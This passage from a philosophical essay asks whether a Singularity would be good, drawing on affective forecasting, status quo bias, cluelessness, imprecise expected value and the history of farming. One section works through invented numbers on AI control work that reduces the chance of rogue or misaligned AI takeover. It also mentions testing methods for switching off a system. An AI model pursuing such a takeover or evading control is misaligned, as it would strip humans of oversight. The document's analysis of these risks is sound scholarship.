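Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had both worked on the tenure study, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended it with a further experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). Some people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among others who read the story itself, those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, not reliably different from the prediction, while those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged only 2.93.

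The two camps disagree about the size of the error, but both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. That is the relevant error for judging a way of life, because people living after a Singularity would presumably not spend their days thinking about it, just as few of us spend ours thinking about the invention of the steam engine.

Making every forecast more cheerful would be the wrong way to correct for this. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) suggests that people probably underestimate how bad mental illness and chronic pain are. So although we may be too pessimistic about a world that merely looks strange, we may not be pessimistic enough about one in which some minds are in constant low-level pain.

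### The pull of the familiar

People also tend to prefer an arrangement because it is the one they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Slides published by the National Academies, the American scientific academies, describe an experiment in which researchers paid one group of students with mugs and another with chocolate bars, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. If the groups were equal in size and alike in their tastes, half the students should have wanted to swap, whatever those tastes were. When a share $m$ of people prefer mugs, $1-m$ of the mug group and $m$ of the chocolate group hold the gift they like less, and the average of these is

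$$\frac{(1-m)+m}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Some students may not have cared enough to bother, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected the same bias behind a well-known thought experiment. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, and asked whether you would plug in. Most people say no, and many philosophers infer that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard reversed the choice by telling his subjects they were already in the machine. In the version retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man apologises for a mix-up and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. If people cared about reality as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, nearly all of the subjects should have left, but many wanted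 to stay. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias explains both sets of answers, so refusing Nozick's machine is not good evidence that people value reality.

That conclusion may go too far, because people had other reasons to stay. A woman might refuse to leave the only husband and children she has ever known, even if they are simulated, and it would be odd to call that inertia. De Brigard himself now mentions risk aversion alongside status quo bias in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). Answers to Nozick's original question are just as hard to interpret. His first version let people out of the machine every two years, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a test by Dan Weijers in which 9 per cent of those who refused to plug in objected to this detail, saying something like that coming out so often would be depressing. In *Nozick's experience machine*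 (2018), Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with less invasive alternatives such as a pill, because people may dislike the equipment more than the illusion.

These experiments still give us reason to be cautious about how people would judge a Singularity. If we refused to enter a world of merged minds, it might be only because we are used to separate ones.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect the bias. They would ask someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is about right. They devised the test for debates about raising human intelligence, but a reference page on the Alignment Forum, *Reversal test*, applies it to lifespan. Someone might oppose raising the average lifespan from 80 years to 160 because people would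 get bored and the old would never give up their jobs. She probably wouldn't want to cut it to 40 either, although that would reduce both problems, so she must believe that 80 is close to the best figure. She might be right, but only a few of the many possible lifespans can be better than both slightly shorter and slightly longer ones, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one of them.

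The main objection is that a life of about 80 years may suit people because they have fitted their careers, marriages and pensions to it. Any large change, in either direction, would spoil the fit. A defender of the test can answer that people could fit these things to a longer life as well. Adjusting would be a real burden, but it would fall mostly on the generations who lived through the change, while the benefits could last much longer.

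Even when someone has no good answer to the test, it supports only a modest conclusion. Purely for illustration, let the value of an average lifespan of $L$ years be

$$V(L) = L - \frac{L^2}{400}$$

On this formula 80 years scores 64 and 160 years scores 96, so the opponent of longer lives was wrong. But the score peaks at 200 years, and 500 years scores −125. The test can show that we have no good reason to think the present value is best, but not how far we should move from it, and a Singularity might bring very large changes in many respects at once. Some of those changes also have no obvious reverse. We can imagine shorter lives, but it isn't clear what the opposite of being able to copy yourself would be.

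### Lives with nobody to report on them

Gilbert's and Riis's teams could measure people's errors because other people were already living the lives being judged. Healthy people's guess about dialysis was too low by 0.70 − (−0.38) = 1.08 points. Anyone who knows this can raise her next guess about dialysis by about a point, and might cautiously make a similar correction for another chronic illness. The findings could also help people judge the human lives that a Singularity might bring about early on. For example, people who say they would be permanently miserable if machines made all the important decisions may well be overestimating how long the misery would last.

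Someone who adds a point to her guess about life on dialysis has no reason to add the same point to a guess about a merged mind. The correction works for dialysis because the patients and the people guessing are all human, with much the same ability to get used to things. The designers of a posthuman mind could leave that ability out, or make it so strong that the mind would be content with anything.

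Even a perfect record of a posthuman's moods would not settle what its life was worth. Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness because of its effect on these. A mind that recorded the top mood every 90 minutes for a thousand years might be leading a magnificent life, or it might be one of the blissful minds without friendship or knowledge that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about.

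## What unforeseen consequences do to expected value

Someone who knew the worth of every kind of posthuman life would still have to weigh the Singularity's possible outcomes by their probabilities, including outcomes nobody has foreseen. Many people don't see this as a serious obstacle. We never know all the consequences of what we do, but we sensibly judge some choices better than others, because calculating an expected value requires only probabilities. If good surprises are as likely and as large as bad ones, they cancel out, and we can compare choices by their foreseeable consequences alone.

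Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argued that we have no idea what most of our acts will lead to in the long run, and that the long run may contain most of the good and harm they do. If so, we are clueless, meaning that we have no adequate ground for believing that an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. An essay that borrows his title replies that what matters is a separate question from whether we can keep track of it. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who accepts that consequences matter and wants to know whether those of the Singularity would be good.

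### When surprises cancel

Lenman's argument relies on acts that affect who is born. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), he thinks such acts normally have "massive and inscrutable causal ramification", so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, every earlier choice that led to Kühberger's birth also helped to bring about the Nazi state.

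*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains that trivial acts can have such effects too. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you slightly change the timing of the rest of both your journeys. You delay other people by a few seconds, they delay others, and some of these people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds can change which sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping.

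An act's many unforeseen effects will usually not cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum will on average be about 80 away from zero. With a million effects it will be about 800 away, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. A foreseen benefit of 1 is tiny by comparison. Greaves accepts that we can therefore hardly ever be much more than 50 per cent confident that an act will prove better than its alternative in hindsight.

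She denies that this is a problem for judgement in advance. Helping the old woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her could just as plausibly lead to one. If the probability is one in a million either way and the dictator is worth −1,000,000, each act has an expected loss of 1 from this possibility, and the difference between them is zero. The same is true of every other story of this kind, so the foreseen benefit to the old woman determines which act has the higher expected value.

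This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, under which you should give two possibilities equal probabilities if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and many philosophers agree with him, because the answer can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers. The probability of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves replies that this is an objection only to using the principle everywhere. People rely on it when they toss an unfamiliar coin, and medical researchers rely on something like it when they start a trial with no assumption about which treatment works. In the case of the old woman, each story has an exact counterpart with the two acts swapped.

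*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate the cases that allow this reasoning from those that don't, so cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks. There may well be no sharp line between them, but the exact counterparts make the old woman's case about as clear as such a case can be, and the Singularity differs greatly from it.

### Which kind of case the Singularity is

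Greaves contrasts such simple cases with complex ones. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves's main example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have good data on how many children's lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population. The population may grow because the children survive and have children of their own, or it may grow less than expected because parents who lose fewer children choose to have fewer. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. It could strain the natural world, or it could produce more inventions. These arguments are reasonable but differ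 in kind, and the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires us to give two claims equal probability just because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

Some effects of the Singularity are like those of helping the old woman. For instance, it would change who meets whom, but a world without it would contain just as many chance meetings, so those effects can cancel. We can test whether other effects cancel by looking for equally plausible counterparts in a world without the Singularity. A superintelligence might cure every disease within a decade, or it might take the land and energy that people need to live. Both outcomes are far less plausible without a superintelligence, so they don't cancel in the same way.

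We can't assume that the good and bad outcomes of the Singularity itself cancel out. For every mind that wants as much pleasure as possible, we can describe another that wants as much suffering as possible, but the second is less likely to be built because few builders would choose suffering. A mind that is indifferent to us is also less likely to benefit us by accident than to harm us to the same degree by destroying us.

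Dividing the probability evenly among the outcomes doesn't work either. The good outcome gets a probability of a half if we list the outcomes as "good" and "bad", but a third if we list them as "the machines serve us", "the machines ignore us" and "the machines fight us". As with the books, we have no reason to prefer one list to the other.

The Singularity is therefore a complex case, and an unusually severe one. Past progress gives reason for hope, and the range of goals a mind could have gives reason for fear, but nobody has a common scale for weighing one against the other.

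### A probability between 0.3 and 0.8

One response to a complex case is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone might think the evidence rules out a 5 or 95 per cent chance of a good Singularity, but find no reason to favour any number between 30 and 80 per cent over the others. On this approach, she should keep all the numbers in that range and calculate the expected value with each.

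Let a good outcome be worth +100 and a bad one −100, with a world without the Singularity at zero. If $p$ is the probability of the good outcome, then

$$EV = 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

At $p = 0.3$ the expected value is −40, and at $p = 0.8$ it is +60. The sign changes at 0.5, well inside the range, so the evidence doesn't determine whether the prospect is good or bad. It also doesn't show that the prospect is neutral, because zero is only one of the many possible values between −40 and +60.

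If we use the middle of the range to calculate expected value, the result depends on whether we write the range as probabilities or as odds. The midpoint between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.55, which gives an expected value of +10. Written as odds, 0.3 is 3 to 7, or about 0.43, and 0.8 is 4 to 1, or 4. The midpoint between those odds is about 2.21, which is a probability of about 0.69 and gives an expected value of about +38. The evidence is the same in both calculations, and nothing in it makes probabilities a better scale than odds for finding a midpoint.

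With a set of probabilities, we can no longer simply choose the act with the highest expected value, because which act that is may depend on which probability in the set we use. Mogensen compares three rules that could replace this one. The maximality rule permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The liberal rule is stricter, and permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. The Γ-maxmin ("gamma-maxmin") rule chooses the act whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

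Suppose a government has a fund to prepare for the Singularity and can spend it in three ways. If it spends it all on preparing for a good outcome, it gains 10 if the outcome is good and loses 10 if it is bad. If it spends it all on preparing for a bad outcome, these payoffs are reversed. If it splits the money, it loses 1 either way, because running two programmes costs more.

| Plan | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.8 | Maximality | Liberal | Γ-maxmin |
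|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a good outcome | −4 | +6 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Prepare for a bad outcome | +4 | −6 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Split the money | −1 | −1 | permitted | forbidden | required |

No value of $p$ makes splitting the money the best plan, so the liberal rule forbids it. Γ-maxmin requires splitting because its worst result is the least bad. Mogensen objects that Γ-maxmin makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and that so much pessimism can't be rationally required, even if it is permitted. He finds faults in every rule but concludes that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

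When the only choice is between the Singularity and no Singularity, the liberal rule and maximality both permit either option. Γ-maxmin forbids the Singularity, since −40 is worse than zero. But Γ-maxmin is a policy of caution, and someone could follow it without believing the Singularity would be bad.

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. By his figures, the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Singer had argued that anyone who wants to do the most good should obviously prefer saving lives. Mogensen replies that most of the difference in expected value comes from the distant future. If human extinction would be a large enough loss, a change in its probability of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh everything else, and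 we don't know whether either donation would raise or lower that probability. On some reasonable probabilities, giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value, so maximality permits giving to either. Mogensen admits that he can't prove our probabilities should be so spread out and that his case rests partly on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice, but he doesn't know how to defend that belief without understating our uncertainty.

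Greaves contrasts cluelessness with the indifference of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good options because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Most people in the ass's position would pick either option without discomfort. A clueless person does feel discomfort, and Greaves doubts that maximality (which she calls "liberal", a name Mogensen gives to the stricter rule) can explain it, because under maximality both acts are permitted. She thinks a more promising explanation is that there is no definite answer as to whether either act is permitted. Cluelessness describes the Singularity better than a tie does. A small benefit such as the cure for colds would break a tie, but adding 1 to a range from −40 to +60 leaves the sign open.

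### Outcomes that nobody has conceived

So far, we have assumed that the list includes every outcome. Unawareness is the further problem that some outcomes are missing because nobody has thought of them, like the forgotten mine shaft under the insured house. We can try to repair the list by adding a "none of the above" entry, often called the catch-all.

A catch-all for unforeseen possibilities can have a sensible probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson observe that people seem able to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. For example, a builder who met unforeseen trouble in 12 of his last 40 renovations can reasonably put the probability of unforeseen trouble in the next one at about 0.3.

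The value of the catch-all, "none of the above", is harder to estimate than its probability. The builder can average what his 12 surprises cost him because he now knows what they were. Without such a record, we would need to know the value and probability of each outcome the catch-all covers. We don't, because any outcome we could describe well enough to value would already be on the list. For the Singularity, even the probability of the catch-all is a guess, because there are no past Singularities to count.

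Suppose, then, that outcomes nobody has conceived have a total probability of 0.2, and that their average value could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. The range is wider than for the listed outcomes because whoever made the list may have missed what matters most. The catch-all contributes between 0.2 × (−1,000) = −200 and 0.2 × 1,000 = +200. The listed outcomes now share the remaining probability of 0.8, so if the earlier range applies to them, they contribute between 0.8 × (−40) = −32 and 0.8 × 60 = +48. Altogether,

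$$-232 \le EV \le +248$$

Better evidence about the listed outcomes would hardly help. If research proved that the good one was four times as likely as the bad one, together they would contribute exactly +48, but the total could still be anything from −152 to +248. The total would be certain to be positive only if the catch-all's probability were below 60/1,060, or a little under 6 per cent. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and a narrower range would make the total less uncertain. If the unconceived outcomes averaged between −100 and +100, they would contribute only between −20 and +20. But anyone who uses the narrower range needs a reason to think that the surprises will be no bigger than the outcomes we have already thought of.

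Anthony DiGiovanni has written at length about this problem, mainly in discussion with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that even the outcomes on our list are described too vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the machines turn everything they can reach into paperclips and one in which they leave people 1 per cent of it. He proposes that we describe several more specific versions of each outcome, give each version a value, and calculate the expected value under every reasonable set of weights. On his proposal, one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every such set, which is close to the maximality rule.

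He tests the proposal on AI control, measures that stop an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong aims. He considers four possible futures, in which the lasting values are those of rogue AIs, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, or something else. In one of his examples, work on AI control reduces the probability of the rogue future by two percentage points and spreads them over the other three. The two valuations below differ only in the value assigned to a future run by benevolent humans.

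| Future | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In the second version, the work succeeds in preventing AIs from taking over but still makes things worse. DiGiovanni allows for this because people might reflect less, or be more stubborn about philosophy, than the AIs they kept out of power. He says that he made up the numbers and that we have no grounds for more precise ones, so the example shows what follows if our uncertainty is this great. A reader who can't believe that benevolent humans would produce a worse future than rogue AIs can drop the second version, and this comparison then favours the work.

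### Replies to cluelessness

DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer any strategy to any other. Many people find this hard to accept. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays in reply and offered up to $50,000 for a truly exceptional one.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, a later summary with answers to critics, that knowing nothing about the unconceived outcomes doesn't justify valuing them at zero on average, because ignorance of the direction is no evidence of perfect balance. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy could help dangerous AIs to take power. She should now wonder whether she has missed other drawbacks, and how many. The drawbacks and benefits that occur to people also depend on their interests, whom they talk to and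 what they hope to find. A commenter objected that if we know which way we are biased, we can correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that we have signs of bias in several directions and can't tell their net effect. This seems a good answer for the Singularity, since both enthusiasts and alarmists have contributed heavily to the list of outcomes.

Other critics insist that a rational person must have precise probabilities. In the discussion thread *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one commenter argues that however little you know, your estimates will still differ from one problem to another, so you are never entirely without a number. The philosopher Adam Elga has supported precision with a pair of bets, which Mogensen describes and which we can adapt to the Singularity. The first bet pays $15 if the Singularity turns out badly and loses $10 if it turns out well. The second pays $15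 if it turns out well and loses $10 if it turns out badly. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the probability of a good outcome is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and +$7.50, and the second between −$2.50 and +$10. Maximality permits refusing each of them, so it seems to permit throwing away a certain $5. (Collecting the winnings after a bad Singularity might be difficult.)

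A defender of imprecision can say that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, and that two choices may each be permitted without being permitted as a pair. Even if Elga is right, he shows only that we should have some precise probability, not which one. A person who settles on 0.55 gets an expected value of +10, while another with the same evidence who settles on 0.45 gets −10. Both can now act without hesitating, but they have reached opposite verdicts and neither can show that the other made a mistake, so their verdicts depend too little on the evidence.

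Greaves herself wonders whether the argument from cluelessness proves too much. People face complex cases when they choose a job, have children or give up caffeine, and those who are paralysed by such choices seem unwell rather than unusually rational. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices have the same structure, but says that we understand the mechanisms of everyday life much better and have a record of past success. So we can put some trust in our hunches about jobs, but not in our hunches about the good of the whole cosmos, because people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions about it. He can't say exactly where to draw the line, but any reasonable line would put the Singularity among the cases where we can't trust our hunches. It is by definition a transition after which our present models fail, and our hunches rely on those models.

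The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that the effects of an act fade with time, and Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. The old woman's case is evidence against this, because a change in who is born affects more people in each generation. The effects of the Singularity won't fade either if the first superintelligence permanently settles which values govern the future. But this lock-in could make the effects of other acts fade. On Bostrom's track hypothesis, the world ends up near the same attractor whatever route it takes, so an act that doesn't influence which values win may have little lasting effect. We would then be less clueless about most things people did before the Singularity, but not about the Singularity itself.

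Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, worry that cluelessness could stop people from deciding anything, or make every decision impossibly demanding. They respond by distinguishing choosing the right act from choosing sensibly. A clueless person can often choose sensibly by using a heuristic, a simple rule for deciding, and ignoring the distant future. Similarly, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, an essay from August 2026, recommends preferring simple and robust arguments and setting unawareness aside on practical grounds. DiGiovanni objects that "this rule favours the act" doesn't explain why the act would have better consequences. He is right, and the objection matters much more to someone judging the Singularity than to someone making everyday decisions. A rule such as "be wary of steps you can't take back" may be an excellent guide to conduct, but a person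 can follow it and still have no idea whether the Singularity would be good.

### Judging the event and judging an act

Most of this debate is about acts, such as giving to a charity or working on AI safety. The Singularity is an event, and we can be clueless about an event without being clueless about an act that influences it.

In the first example, the expected value of the Singularity was $200p - 100$, which runs from −40 to +60. Suppose a safety measure raises the probability of the good outcome by 0.05, whatever that probability was to begin with. The gain is

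$$[200(p+0.05)-100] - [200p-100] = 10$$

The unknown $p$ has dropped out. With the measure, the Singularity's expected value runs from −30 to +70, so we still can't say whether the Singularity would be good, but we know the measure would make it better. If the measure cost nothing and had no other effects, every rule that Mogensen considers would recommend it.

The catch-all also cancels out of the comparison if unconceived outcomes have the same probability, say 0.2, and the same average value with or without the measure. The measure could then move 0.05 of the remaining probability from the bad outcome to the good one and still gain exactly 10. But if it also changed the probability of the unconceived outcomes by 0.02, that could add or subtract about 20, twice the expected gain. On these figures, we can recommend the measure only if we are confident that it changes that probability by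 less than about one percentage point and doesn't make the unconceived outcomes worse in some other way.

Conversely, nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but it may be unclear whether a particular project would make it more or less likely. DiGiovanni says an intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target would be good overall, and implementation robustness if it would change the target as intended without doing greater harm elsewhere. AI control might lack implementation robustness because it could make companies complacent, so that they build dangerous systems sooner. In another of his examples, the work reduces the probability of a rogue future by 0.002. The net effect is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to a future run by benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to other futures, some of them worse.

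People who say that some acts are robustly good often show that a disaster would be very bad, but only assume that trying to prevent it helps. Mogensen is sceptical even of projects aimed directly at the long-term future, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their final aim. But some acts have results that people can check along the way. For example, a laboratory can test a method for switching off a system, which gives some evidence about whether the method would work when needed. Such tests reduce uncertainty about the intended effect, though they don't rule out every side effect.

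The distinction helps least with the largest decision, whether to start the Singularity or prevent it altogether. Most of the unknown amounts are the same with or without a measure that makes the Singularity slightly safer, so they can cancel out when the two options are compared. When the choice is between starting the Singularity and preventing it, only one option includes the event, so everything unknown about it stays in the comparison. In the second worked example, the difference between starting it and preventing it is anywhere from −232 to +248.

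## What earlier transitions show

People deciding whether to start the Singularity can reduce what they don't know about it by studying earlier changes of the same kind. Human life has changed so much that people's models of it no longer fit at least twice, once after they took up farming and again after they took up machine industry. We know how both changes turned out, at least so far. If a well-informed person at the start of either could have judged it correctly, perhaps we can judge the Singularity correctly too.

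### Judging from the beginning

Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, gives three reasons why a technological revolution is hard to assess in its early stages. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, it is unclear what part human choice plays in bringing it about, and it changes culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short companion piece, suggests asking how our moral principles and methods of assessment would have fared at the start of earlier revolutions. Gutenberg's press, for example, allowed printers to mass-produce the Bible and helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution. A few hundred years later, printers used an improved version to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*.

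People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, over many generations, and no band of foragers could have kept the world from farming by refusing to plant. Yet when we ask whether farming was a mistake, we imagine someone who could have decided against it. By the time a change is big enough for people to see its effects, it is usually hard to stop, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

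In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton had asked the more general question of why people who act deliberately so often bring about things they did not expect. He found five causes. The first is ignorance, and the second is error, especially the assumption that what worked before will work again. Third, people may want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. Fourth, they may feel bound by a basic value to do their duty whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant who worked hard and lived frugally for religious reasons, and so grew rich, which weakened his taste for frugality. Fifth, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer helped persuade them to organise, and their unions then slowed that process.

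Better forecasting would help mainly with ignorance and error. It might do nothing for a laboratory racing a competitor and thinking only about the next release. Self-defeating predictions also make hindsight less reliable. If a warning about the Singularity persuades people to take precautions, the outcome may be good because of the warning, and the person who gave it will look foolish. Merton added that unforeseen consequences are not always undesirable, so a long history of surprises does not by itself show that earlier transitions did harm.

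### Farming and the evidence of the bones

People in the Fertile Crescent began farming about 12,000 years ago. The physiologist Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* in the title of a 1987 magazine article. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey suggested that men's average height fell from about 175 centimetres at the end of the last ice age to 160 by 3000 BC. At a burial site in Illinois, the skeletons of maize farmers had many more signs of anaemia and poor childhood nutrition than those of the foragers who had lived there before them. Diamond also blamed farming for epidemics, class divisions and inequality between the sexes.

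Height is a reasonable measure of childhood health, because hungry or sick children grow less. But height also runs in families, and in much of Europe the first farmers were largely newcomers who replaced the local foragers. If the newcomers came from a shorter population, we could learn nothing about the effects of farming from their shorter skeletons.

To deal with this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues used only European skeletons that had also yielded DNA, 167 in all, and estimated each person's height from the long bones (*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, 2022).

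| Period | Women, average height (skeletons) | Men, average height (skeletons) |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 157.3 cm (9) | 168.6 cm (14) |
| Neolithic (the first farmers) | 151.0 cm (15) | 164.5 cm (31) |
| Copper Age | 154.8 cm (27) | 165.5 cm (33) |
| Bronze Age | 155.6 cm (12) | 167.3 cm (19) |
| Iron Age | 158.2 cm (4) | 165.8 cm (3) |

They then used the DNA to estimate how tall each person should have been. Relative to these estimates, the first farmers were an average of 3.82 centimetres shorter than people who lived before farming. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

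This result is fragile. The DNA scores explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so they missed most of the inherited variation. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, which chance would produce about one time in eight. The later recovery almost disappeared, since the first farmers were now only 0.38 centimetres shorter, relative to expectation, than the people who came after them. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) studied the thigh bones of 659 people from across western Eurasia, a much larger sample, and found that the first farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them and that the difference was at least partly genetic.

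The case is stronger in some other regions. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 centimetres shorter after people there began producing food. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a review that found shrinking stature in 14 analyses from several continents, but also mentions places where stature held steady or rose. Where people did shrink, farming may not have been the only cause. According to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, bodies in many regions were getting smaller before anyone there began farming. Uzoigwe (2026), in *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, points to vitamin D, which children need to grow. Farmers' food contained much less of it than foragers' food, and the European winter sun is too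 weak for the skin to make up the difference. If he is right, part of the harm came from farming in a dark climate rather than from farming itself.

Smaller bodies may also be a sign of higher fertility rather than misery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that the bodies of early Mediterranean farmers may have put energy into having more children at the expense of growth.

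Damaged bones are no easier to interpret. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a child who dies within a week of falling ill leaves bones without lesions, while a tougher child who survives for years has time to develop them. A cemetery where many skeletons have lesions might therefore hold the healthier population. Anthropologists are still working on the problem, and McFadden, Anderson and colleagues returned to it in July 2026 in *From Optimism to Opportunity*. Even so, *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* reports that the lesions predict markers of immune function in living adults.

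Height and bone lesions don't measure everything that matters in a life. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Children also generally start work earlier in farming societies than in hunter-gatherer ones. Someone who cares about leisure could agree with Diamond even if the first farmers were no shorter than foragers.

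The date at which we judge farming matters too. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, and describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. At 25 years to a generation, that is 240 generations. People who looked back after a hundred generations would have had more hindsight than we have on anything since the Bronze Age, and would still have been judging before the recovery was complete. (Given what happened to the recovery in Marciniak's sample, some of it may be due to new people moving in.)

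Farming probably made life worse for many of the first farmers, although the evidence for Europe is weaker now than when Diamond wrote. But anyone who calls it a mistake has to say by what standard, and Diamond mentions the main point in its favor in the same article, which is that farming feeds many more people from the same land.

### Five million foragers or five hundred million farmers

Whether the extra people count in farming's favour is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. Suppose one world has 5 million foragers, each with a welfare of 10, and another has 500 million farmers, each with a welfare of 6. These figures are invented, and zero on the scale means a life no better for the person than no life at all.

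The total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare. The foragers' world scores 5 million × 10 = 50 million and the farmers' world 500 million × 6 = 3,000 million, so on this view farming made the world 60 times better. The average view ranks worlds by welfare per person. On that view the score fell from 10 to 6, and Diamond was right. Supporters of the two views could agree on all the skeletal evidence and still disagree about whether farming made the world better.

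Both views have consequences that most people dislike. On the total view, farming would have been an improvement even if it had reduced welfare to 0.11, because 500 million × 0.11 = 55 million. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast number of lives barely worth living counts as better than a smaller number of excellent ones. On the average view, adding people whose lives are pure torment can count as an improvement. If everyone alive has a welfare of −10, adding the same number of people at −9 raises the average to −9.5, even though the only change is that twice as many people are suffering.

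Some philosophers prefer a compromise in which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level $c$. Each person then contributes his or her welfare minus $c$. The foragers' world is better if

$$5(10-c) > 500(6-c), \quad \text{that is, if } c > 5.96$$

With a critical level of 5, the farmers' world still scores higher, at 500 million to 25 million. The foragers' world scores higher only if we set the level so high that the farmers' lives are hardly worth adding.

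We could also ignore the totals and ask whom farming harmed. The children of the first farmers may have been worse off than if their parents had kept foraging. People born thousands of years later can't make that complaint, because without farming they would never have existed.

Writers on humanity's long-term future often assume something close to the total view. *Existential Risk*, for instance, assumes for simplicity that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. In the example, farming multiplied the population by a hundred. A Singularity whose inhabitants could copy themselves might multiply it by many millions. The choice between the total and average views could then determine whether we judged the Singularity good or bad, almost regardless of how good the lives were. Even complete historical records of farming wouldn't tell us which view to choose.

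### What people expected of machinery

The Industrial Revolution is a much better test than farming because people wrote down what they expected from it. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that the poor could never permanently escape poverty. As Bostrom (2009) explains, Malthus thought that any improvement in their condition would leave them with more surviving children, until the population outgrew the food supply and incomes fell back to subsistence. This was a fair account of most earlier centuries, but it stopped being true of Britain within a few decades. His prediction is a good example of what Merton meant by error.

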